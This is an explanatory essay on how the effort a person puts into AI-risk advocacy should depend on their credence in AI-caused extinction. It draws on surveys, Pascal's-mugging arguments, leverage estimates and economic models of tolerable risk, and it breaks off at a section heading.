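# How advocacy effort should depend on one's credence in AI-caused extinction

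## What the question asks and what people believe

Advocacy about AI risk means trying to change what the public, companies or governments believe or do about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). It includes public alarm, meaning warnings to a general audience that AI may kill everyone, and quieter work such as briefing a legislator's staff. How much advocacy a person should do depends on how likely they think extinction is, but that relationship is hard to work out.

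Suppose one person puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 2% and another puts it at 60%. Perhaps the second should campaign thirty times as hard, since their estimate is thirty times as high. Perhaps both should campaign equally hard, because a 2% chance of everyone dying is already reason enough to do most of what anyone can do. A commenter on the newsletter of Richard Hanania, an American political writer, took roughly this view of 2% and 17%, thinking that either figure should prompt attempts to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Or perhaps the two people should campaign for different things. Someone at 60% may want to stop AI development entirely, while someone at 2% may want to keep most of it and press for better safety tests.

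A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, here the claim that AI will cause human extinction. AI researchers informally call a credence in an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". They discussed it mainly among themselves until September 2026, when it reached the general public after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning on X. The warning drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

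The usual tool for getting from a credence to a decision is *expected value*, the average of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 2% chance of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $20. With a 60% chance, its expected value is $600. If campaigning were like holding that ticket, the thirty-to-one answer would be right. But campaigning does good only if it changes what happens. The calculation therefore requires both the *baseline risk*, which is the probability of extinction if the person does nothing, and the *risk reduction*, which is the number of percentage points by which the person's act lowers it. A campaign that moved the risk from 60% to 59% would save the same expected number of lives as one that moved it from 2% to 1%. Much of the disagreement about advocacy is about whether that one point is easier to win from a high baseline or a low one.

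### Different numbers without disagreement

Two people can give very different values of p(doom) and agree about everything, because they are answering different questions.

People who discuss the risk of AI catastrophe may have different events in mind. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, and its main question about catastrophe covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects humanity to survive but lose all say over its future would include that outcome in their answer. People tend to leave out disempowerment when they repeat the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field),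 gave the researchers' median view as about 10% that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". His wording also adds a condition, that we keep building the technology. Other people name an event without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

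Estimates of AI risk can vary greatly with the event forecasters consider. The Irish Times reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) put the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.1%, more than five times the 0.38% chance they gave to it killing everyone by then.

Time spans matter about as much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, asked a panel in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to kill at least 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the median AI expert answered 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Someone who heard only the 2030 figure would think the expert was a sceptic.

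Small changes in wording also have effects. In autumn 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each respondent who reached that part of the survey one of three versions of the AI Impacts question. All three were about the same outcome, extinction or comparable disempowerment.

| Cause and time span in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
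|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more probable than all of the ways together. The researchers who received the narrower question nevertheless gave the higher median. (No single person contradicted themselves here, since nobody saw two versions.)

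Some estimates also depend on conditions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a conditional claim in its title about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. A reader who is 95% confident in that claim, but sees only a 20% chance that anybody will build superintelligence this century, would have a 19% credence in extinction by that route. The forecasters on the 2026 panel roughly doubled their probabilities when told to assume rapid AI progress. Outside formal surveys, people choose their own conditions or state none. In his notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) lists one estimate of about 50% with no time span and another of 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down.

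Estimates of the risk also depend on what people are expected to do to prevent the disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which participants rate risks anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts rated 24 risks for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, with a much lower bar than extinction (more than a million deaths, for example, or more than $100 billion in losses). Assuming business as usual, they put 18 of the 24 above 10%. When they assumed cost-effective countermeasures, only five stayed above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

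The audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap to several factors, including the added word and the fact that the audience chose to attend an event on the subject.

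For a person deciding whether to campaign, this matters more than the choice of event or date. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some of the low forecasts surely allow for governments banning or curbing the technology. If so, a forecaster may say 2% partly because they expect campaigners to succeed, and it would be circular to conclude from the 2% that nobody needs to campaign. An advocate needs the baseline risk as defined above, which accounts for everyone else's efforts but not the advocate's own. Almost nobody who states a p(doom) says whether it is that figure.

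### What a person can do, and what it costs

The forms of advocacy run from nearly free to very expensive.

- Stating one's view takes most people a few minutes. It may cost an employee of an AI company rather more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X in September 2026 that he put extinction within a decade above 10%.
- Signing a statement adds a name to a text that somebody else wrote. Hundreds of AI scientists and executives did so in 2023, for a one-sentence call to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 more than 1,000 technology employees asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, as Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* recounts.
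- Donating costs money, in whatever amount the donor likes.
- Lobbying means pressing officials for a particular law or decision, and it takes weeks or years, plus some knowledge of how legislatures work. The laws on offer can be drastic. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would forbid the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules.
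- Protesting takes time and attaches a public label to the protester, who may also risk arrest.
- Resigning, as Coxon did, gives up a salary and whatever influence the person had inside the company.

Only some forms of advocacy come in degrees. A donor with 60% credence in AI-caused extinction can give thirty times as much as one with 2% credence, if they have the money, but a person either resigns or doesn't. An all-or-nothing act has a *threshold credence*, the lowest credence at which it is worth doing, so a person's total effort rises in steps as their credence passes successive thresholds. These thresholds differ between people. For example, a retired professor risks less by signing a public statement than someone whose employer builds the AI systems in question.

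Effort spent on advocacy can't be spent on anything else. The closest alternative is technical research on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Soares has done both. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, he stopped paying into his pension roughly a decade ago, having moved from software engineering to full-time alignment research, and he now calls on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. Work against pandemics or nuclear war competes for the same money and hours, as do causes with no link to extinction. A high credence in AI extinction can therefore be a reason to act, but whether it is a reason to campaign depends on what the person is good at and how much others are already doing.

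### The spread of estimates

AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, gives the details. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, which covered extinction or comparable disempowerment with no time limit, the median probability was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings of the question, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

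Hanania reports the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so roughly a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. In the opening puzzle, the person at 2% is in the middle half of this group and the person at 60% is in the top quarter.

Forecasters usually give lower estimates. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. IDM gives a figure near 3% from the same tournament but doesn't say which participants it came from. On the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. The 2100 figure is about half the experts' estimate. However, The Irish Times reports that a group of nine forecasters in 2023 gave a much higher estimate of 30.5% for an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200.

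Two smaller surveys followed the alarm of September 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. In November, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes answers ranging from "low" to 60–80%, the estimate given by three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Some of the 50 said nobody knows enough to give a figure.

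Estimates from well-known individuals span much the same range. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping develop modern AI, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20% over a few decades, based on what he calls a gut feeling. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Soares puts the risk at more than 50% within the next decade.

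Polls usually ask the public this question in words instead of percentages. In October 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts this result with how little most of the people who gave that answer have done about it.

The researchers in the AI Impacts survey, whose median credence was 10%, disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. They agreed more about research, with 72% wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A person can also give extinction a sizeable probability and worry more about something else, such as disinformation. O'Donovan, Gurakan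 and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question.

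## Thornley's coin: the size of the risk and the chance of changing it

Someone can be nearly certain that a disaster is coming and still have no reason to spend money on preventing it, if nothing they could buy would make a difference. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a coin to make this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

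In Thornley's story, God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails, and everybody knows this. A stranger in a dark alley tells a passer-by that he can make the coin land heads, and will do so in return for the passer-by's wallet. The passer-by puts the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at one in a bajillion. The stranger replies that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people.

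An honest stranger would change the result only half the time, since the coin might have landed heads anyway. With a one-in-a-bajillion chance that the stranger is honest and ten bajillion people at stake, handing over the wallet would save five people from hell in expectation. Almost nobody would hand it over, even though that is a lot to gain for one wallet.

### Pascal's mugging

A *Pascal's mugging* is an offer of this type with a payoff so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify accepting. The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of simulated people. The number is far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, but it can be written with a few symbols. By adding one more symbol, a mugger can enormously increase the number of threatened deaths while making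 the threat only slightly more complicated. On the usual rule that simpler hypotheses are more likely, the threat then becomes only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that the infinite value of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days for a wallet worth one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands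 over the wallet.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, relying only on plausible facts about how large humanity's future might be and a tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act affects it. So an AI safety campaigner can't reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging just by pointing out that AI, unlike magic, is real.

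People do make the comparison. They say that working on AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, and others answer that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. Thornley thinks both are wrong. The stranger in the alley could give the same answer, since the chance of hell is 50%, and nobody would find it a reason to pay. (One of his readers agreed that the story works equally well with an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.)

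The chance of making a difference depends on two factors, the baseline risk and the act's *leverage*. Leverage is the chance that the act prevents the disaster, given that the disaster would otherwise happen. In the alley, raising the baseline risk from 50% to 100% would only double the expected value of the offer. The passer-by refuses entirely because the leverage is one in a bajillion. A high p(doom) is a reply to someone who says that disaster is improbable, but not to someone who says "I couldn't stop it anyway".

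The opposite confusion also occurs. *Pascal's mugging*, the Forum's reference entry on the subject, notes that people sometimes apply the term to anything with high stakes, whatever the probability. Used this way, the term would also cover buying life insurance.

### How much one person can change

Thornley rejects the usual defence of AI safety work and offers another. He thinks a given reader's chance of averting disaster is high enough to matter, because the outcome is still undecided and the reader is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who will decide it.

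This shows that a route exists, but not how likely a message is to stay convincing along it. Suppose a message has to pass through four people, and each passes it on convincingly one time in twenty. It then reaches the leader once in 160,000 attempts. If each passes it on convincingly only one time in a hundred, it arrives once in 100 million attempts. Both chances are far better than one in a bajillion, but the first is 625 times the second, and the leader still has to act on the message and succeed.

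The route may be shorter than that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, who had some experience of policymakers, described them as fairly easy to reach and already suspicious of large technology companies. The commenter thought that one conversation with an official or their staff did far more than almost any other intervention, but gave no estimate of how often such a conversation changes anything.

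Most numerical estimates of leverage are for research careers, not advocacy. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures a career's impact in *microdooms*, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. One of its models assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns, and finds that one more career averts 49 microdooms. A simpler, linear model assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 points, and finds that one more career averts 10 microdooms. The post calls its models "extremely naive and simple", and both total risk reductions are assumptions.

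*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a middle estimate in which 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of achieving a 5% reduction in risk, or 10 microdooms each. In its deliberately low estimate, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of a 1% reduction, or a hundredth of a microdoom each. These estimates for the same kind of work differ by a factor of a thousand, while the two credences in the opening puzzle differ only by a factor of thirty. Someone deciding whether to campaign would therefore often learn more from a better estimate of how much they could reduce the risk than from a better estimate of p(doom).

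People take chances much smaller than ten in a million seriously in other settings. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, uses one in a million flights as a comfortable upper bound on the risk of a fatal crash caused by engine failure. A single precaution, such as a pilot's pre-flight briefing, removes only a small part of that risk. Yet Lewis suspects that most people admire pilots who prepare carefully for emergencies they will probably never see, and don't consider them victims of Pascal's mugging. The comparison supports Thornley up to a point, but airlines can check their estimates against records of millions of flights, and no comparable record exists for averted AI catastrophes.

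A government can affect the risk far more than any of its citizens can. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader suggested that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what the world or the United States should do, and assume that large-scale action would work. The participants in that exchange agreed that this assumption is safe enough for the world or the US government. The corresponding assumption about an individual, that if p(doom) is high then you can probably avert it, is much too doubtful to leave unstated. Thornley has himself argued for government action in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, written with Shulman. They say their estimates of the existential risk from AI are close to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% over the next century, and they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks,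 even if future generations count for nothing.

An advocate tries to prevent the disaster by getting a government to act, so their chance of success is the chance that they change what the government does multiplied by the chance that the government then prevents the disaster. The first chance is probably tiny, but the second may be large.

Another commenter argued that small contributions escape the mugging worry if enough of them add up to a large change. If 10,000 campaigners each lower the risk by one microdoom, together they lower it by a full percentage point, and it would be odd for all of them to stay home because each contribution is small. This argument is weaker when the contributions all depend on the same fact. In the mugging, handing over a bajillion wallets achieves nothing if the stranger is lying. The campaigners' chances are partly linked too, since they all fail if no government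 will ever restrain AI. But their success depends on a large political campaign working, and the chance of that isn't one in a bajillion.

### Acts that might raise the risk

The stranger either fixes the coin or does nothing. A reader of Thornley's post objected that AI safety work is different, because it has a small chance of causing disaster as well as a small chance of averting it. According to this reader, most people in the field think some respected projects increase the risk, but they disagree about which ones.

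Campaigns for regulation are an example. Commenters on *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, an essay by an AI optimist who wants the risk taken seriously, worried that public pressure would slow only the companies that care about public opinion. If those companies are also the more careful ones, superintelligence would arrive later but be built by less careful companies. Another version of the worry is that the United States would regulate its research while China carries on and wins the race with a particularly unsafe system. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post in which a university student tries to calculate the value of a safety career, thinks the whole difficulty is having a positive effect. Useless work takes attention away from better work, and exaggerated claims of progress encourage people to relax.

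The possibility of harm matters most for people with low credences, because an act can avert a disaster only if one was coming and cause one only if humanity was otherwise safe. Suppose a campaign would prevent 20 out of every 10 million coming disasters, and cause a disaster in 1 out of every 10 million cases where humanity would otherwise have been safe. With a baseline risk of 60%, it averts 12 disasters and causes 0.4 per 10 million cases. With a baseline of 2%, it averts 0.4 and causes 0.98. The break-even point is a baseline of 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Two people who agree about what the campaign would do can therefore disagree about whether it should exist, even if they ignore its cost.

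### Four curves

How effort should depend on credence depends on how leverage varies with the baseline risk and on what happens as a person does more. Nobody has measured either. The four curves below are illustrations based on simple assumptions and invented inputs, not on Thornley or data. In each, *p* is a person's credence, taken as their baseline risk.

Suppose first that an act removes a fixed fraction of the risk, however large the risk is. A seatbelt, for example, cuts the chance of dying in a crash by roughly the same proportion for good and bad drivers. A campaign that removed 1% of the risk would take 0.01 percentage points off a baseline of 1% and 0.5 points off a baseline of 50%. The benefit is proportional to credence, so the person at 60% should expect thirty times as much benefit from the campaign as the person at 2%.

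The student's calculator makes this assumption, with each doubling of total research effort removing 5% of whatever risk there is. By its estimate, if the chance of catastrophe is 0.75%, a career in safety research does as much good as donating about $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If the chance is 0.38%, the figure is half that, about $2.5 million.

The straight line holds only if leverage is the same at every credence, which is doubtful at high credences. People who put the risk at 95% usually do so because they think that alignment is extremely hard or that companies will not stop. If either is true, a campaign is also less likely to work. The microdoom models instead assume that a career reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, so its value is the same at a baseline of 70% as at 30%.

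A further objection comes from *High risk, low reward*, in which Thorstad argues that a high level of existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, because the people saved are likely to perish in some later catastrophe. In the simplest case, the risk is the same in every century. If it is 20%, a humanity that survives this century can expect five centuries in total, counting this one, compared with fifty if it is 2%. An act that removes 1% of this century's risk gains 0.2 percentage points × 5 centuries in the first case and 0.02 percentage points × 50 centuries in the second. These products are equal, so the higher risk gives no extra reason to act.

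This matters only to people who count future centuries, and only if the risk stays high. Thorstad recognises an exception, the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall very low. He doesn't think the evidence for it is good, but many people who fear AI extinction accept something like it. They expect that humanity will either die when superintelligence arrives or be much safer afterwards.

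Suppose instead that an act shifts the *log-odds* by a fixed amount. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are 0 at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. Howes (2021) explains in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that this scale stretches out the probabilities near zero and one. Going from 60% to 59% lowers the log-odds by 0.04, while going from 2% to 1% lowers them by 0.70. If each unit of effort shifts the log-odds by the same amount, a reduction of one percentage point takes about seventeen times as much effort for someone who starts at 2% as for someone who starts at 60%.

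If the act shifts the log-odds down by a small amount *d*, the risk falls by about *d* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p*(1 − *p*) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. With *d* = 0.01, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points at a credence of 1%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%. The benefit is greatest at 50%, and someone at 99% has as little to gain from the act as someone at 1%. By their own estimates, the person at 60% reduces the risk about twelve times as much as the person at 2%.

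This curve suits a world in which survival depends on passing a threshold of unknown height. A vote in a legislature is a small-scale example, since persuading one more member changes nothing if the bill is sure to pass or sure to fail, but may decide a close vote. The curve takes exactly this shape only if uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. One advantage of the log-odds scale is that an optimist and a pessimist can agree on how much progress a piece of work represents while disagreeing about how far there is to go. According to Ladish's summary in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky goes further and advises people to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival. Taken literally, this advice makes a 0.01 shift in log-odds equally good at every credence. But the number of lives saved depends on percentage points,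 and near 95% a steady push gains few of them, which is one reason a pessimist might prefer a long shot.

For an all-or-nothing act, the curve is a step at the threshold credence. Suppose an employee is considering resigning in protest, and that resigning would remove a hundred-millionth of the risk. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 lives if disaster were otherwise certain, or 80 × *p* lives in expectation at credence *p*. If the employee would resign to save two lives but not fewer, the threshold is 2/80, or 2.5%, so they would stay at 2% and leave at 60%. Above the threshold, the decision is the same whether the risk is 10% or 50%. If resigning removed ten times as much of the risk, the threshold would be 0.25%, and the employee would leave at 2% as well.

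The step requires an indivisible act whose benefit keeps rising with credence. If the benefit peaks in the middle, as it does when the act shifts log-odds, there is a second threshold at high credence. An act that is only just worth doing at 5% is then also only just worth doing at 95%, and not worth doing at 97%. The act's downsides may also depend on credence. For example, people lose credibility for a false alarm only if the disaster doesn't come, so this risk matters more to someone who thinks it probably won't.

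The last curve is for effort that does come in degrees, where the first hours do more than the later ones. A campaigner phones the most receptive officials first. Suppose each unit of effort achieves the same share of whatever good is still left to do, so that *x* units achieve a fraction 1 − e^(−*x*) of the most that the person could ever achieve, and suppose that this maximum is proportional to *p*. The value of a little more effort is then proportional to *p* × e^(−*x*). The person should stop when that value has fallen to the cost, which happens at

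*x* = ln(*p*/*p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the threshold credence, at which even the first minute is barely worthwhile. If *p*₀ is 0.1%, the best effort is 2.3 units at a credence of 1%, 4.6 at 10% and 6.2 at 50%. Every tenfold increase in credence adds the same 2.3 units. The person at 60% should do about twice as much as the person at 2%, which is a long way from thirty times.

That result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If they grow with the logarithm of effort, as the microdoom model with diminishing returns assumes for the whole field, they never reach a maximum. With the same threshold, the best effort is then *p*/*p*₀ − 1, which is 19 units at 2% and 599 at 60%, so effort is again roughly proportional to credence. If the returns grow with the square root of effort, the best effort is proportional to the square of credence, so it is 900 times as large at 60% as at 2%. Although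 most people would run out of time or money long before reaching the best effort, diminishing returns alone don't show that effort should level off.

The table puts the four illustrations side by side, with the two people from the opening puzzle included.

| Credence | Points removed if the act cuts the risk by 1% of itself | Points removed if the act shifts log-odds by 0.01 | Resign, if the threshold is 2.5%? | Best effort in units, if the threshold is 0.1% |
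|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | 2.3 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | Yes | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | Yes | 6.2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 | Yes | 6.4 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 6.9 |

The second and third columns are nearly the same up to 10%, and at 25% the third is only a quarter lower (0.19 points against 0.25). The middle half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey fall within that range. For them, it hardly matters whether effort removes a fraction of the risk or shifts its log-odds, because on either assumption a higher credence is a reason to expect more from the same act. The choice of assumption matters a great deal for people above 50%. They have the most to gain from advocacy if effort removes a fraction of the risk, but if it shifts the log-odds, they have less to gain the higher their credence is.

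### The 5% and 95% condition

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* proposes a simple rule similar to the step with two thresholds. Campaigners who want the public, or able people in AI, to take alignment seriously should give the impression that the risk is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if somebody does. The essay argues that otherwise people have no reason to act and would do better to turn to a worthier crisis or enjoy the time they have left.

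As a rule about what is worth doing, this has the fault that Thornley complains of, because it depends on the level of the risk before and after the action and not on the difference between them. An action that leaves the risk at 50% passes both tests but achieves nothing. One that cuts the risk from 4% to zero fails, as does one that cuts it from 99% to 96%, though either would save hundreds of millions of lives in expectation. The essay also departs from the rule when it says that a 1% chance of the biosphere collapsing would justify treating the matter as a crisis, and that raising the chance of a flourishing galactic civilisation by a fraction of a percent would be worth trillions of lives.

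The rule makes more sense as a claim about attention. The essay starts from the premise that people are tired of crises and will pay attention to a new one only if it seems plausible, avoidable and serious. Listeners who hear "2%" may dismiss AI as one of the many things that probably won't happen, and those who hear "99%" may ignore it because they think they can't change it. Whether the cut-offs really are at 5% and 95% depends on the audience, and the essay has no data on this. It also asks pessimists not to exaggerate, but accepts that those who sincerely believe the risk will stay above 95% should say so.

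One piece of the essay's advice follows from the existence of a lower threshold. It suggests that a pessimist in a debate should first ask the other person how likely disaster is if nobody acts. If the answer is under 5%, the probability is worth arguing about. If it is higher, the two should stop arguing about the number and work out the details of a solution they both find plausible.

Some readers thought this was too crude. One objected that "the risk if we act" lumps together very different actions, some of which only feel helpful, and that a person's p(doom) ought to influence which one they choose. The reader argued that a risk above 99.9% implies a problem with very few solutions, so any vaguely plausible effort would probably still leave it above 99%. In that case, the reader said, telling a researcher that their approach is hopeless may do some good, since it frees them to try something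 else. The optimist had wanted people to try everything at once, which the reader thought would be enough if the problem were five times as hard as one might hope. If it were 100,000 times as hard, the reader thought, people would have to discard most ideas and aim very precisely.

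## Models of what a society should give up to avoid extinction

Governments have much more leverage than individuals, so it helps to know how much a whole society should give up for safety. Several economists have modeled this choice. Their answers range from almost nothing to almost everything, largely because they value a human life so differently.

### Growth against survival

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model the decision of a *benevolent social planner*, an imaginary ruler who wants only the good of humanity and whom everyone obeys. The planner chooses between two worlds. In one, people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and AI poses no risk of extinction. In the other, people build *transformative AI*, which does every economically valuable task better than they do, and it takes over the important decisions. Then either everyone dies at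 once, or consumption grows by about 30% a year forever.

The model assumes that slow human decisions would hold the economy back, so the planner can't have both 30% growth and people in charge. Somebody who expects well-controlled AI to deliver most of the growth would deny that the planner has to choose between them.

The planner's decision depends on the risk of extinction once AI has taken over, which can be much higher than a person's p(doom). Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals which were right at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Someone who puts each of these at one half has a p(doom) of 19%. But the same person puts the probability of extinction at 75% if AI takes over, which the planner would have to weigh against the growth.

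How much risk the planner will accept depends mainly on *risk aversion*, written θ. In this model, θ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Consumption *C*, measured in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, gives a utility of

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

or ln *C* when θ is exactly 1. Death has a utility of zero. When θ is 1 or less, utility grows without limit as people get richer. When θ is 1.5, it can never exceed 2, however rich they become. The planner also applies a *discount rate*, usually 3%, so that a benefit next year counts for about 3% less than the same benefit now.

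Let *W*₀ be the discounted total of utility in the world without the takeover, and *W*₁ the total if the takeover goes well. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ = *W*₀, so the highest tolerable risk is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁. With θ at 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, which Growiec and Prettner treat as their baseline, it comes to 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but that is a slip. The table it describes has a probability of 0.00280447, and the later discussion also gives 0.28%.)

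The tolerable risk depends much more on θ than on the discount rate or growth. It stays between 0.08% and 0.28% for discount rates between 0.2% and 5%, and between 0.11% and 0.30% for growth rates between 5% and 40%. But the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction at θ = 1 and only about 0.001% at θ = 2. At θ = 0.7, with the same growth and discounting, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

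The results are this sensitive because people in the model are already very rich. The published figures fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum. At θ = 1.5, people that rich already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility. Even unlimited growth would add less than half a percent, so it wouldn't justify a more than half a percent chance of losing everything. Dividing a yearly consumption of $47,000 by a minimum of one dollar would give this multiple, but nobody can live on a dollar a year.

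The problem also shows up in how many years of consumption a year of life is assumed to be worth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, derives this number from American policy. Government agencies value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that person has left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times yearly consumption per person. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply a multiple of about 430 at θ = 1.5. The last column below, which is in neither paper, combines Jones's multiple of six with Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates.

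| Risk aversion (θ) | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth to the planner | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that a society should refuse a risk of a few percent. If life is valued as American agencies value it, a planner at any of the three levels of risk aversion would take the gamble if they think the risk is 2% and refuse it if they think the risk is 60%, though the refusal is narrow at θ = 1.

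Jones's simplest model gives a result close to the step at a threshold credence described earlier. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries some risk of extinction. People should keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That value starts at six and rises as people get richer. If the risk is 1% a year, the ratio is 10. With θ at 1, the value takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so they should never start. The threshold is about 1.7% a year. Two planners whose estimates of the yearly risk differ by one percentage point could therefore disagree about whether to use AI for 40 years or not at all.

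### When people are dying anyway

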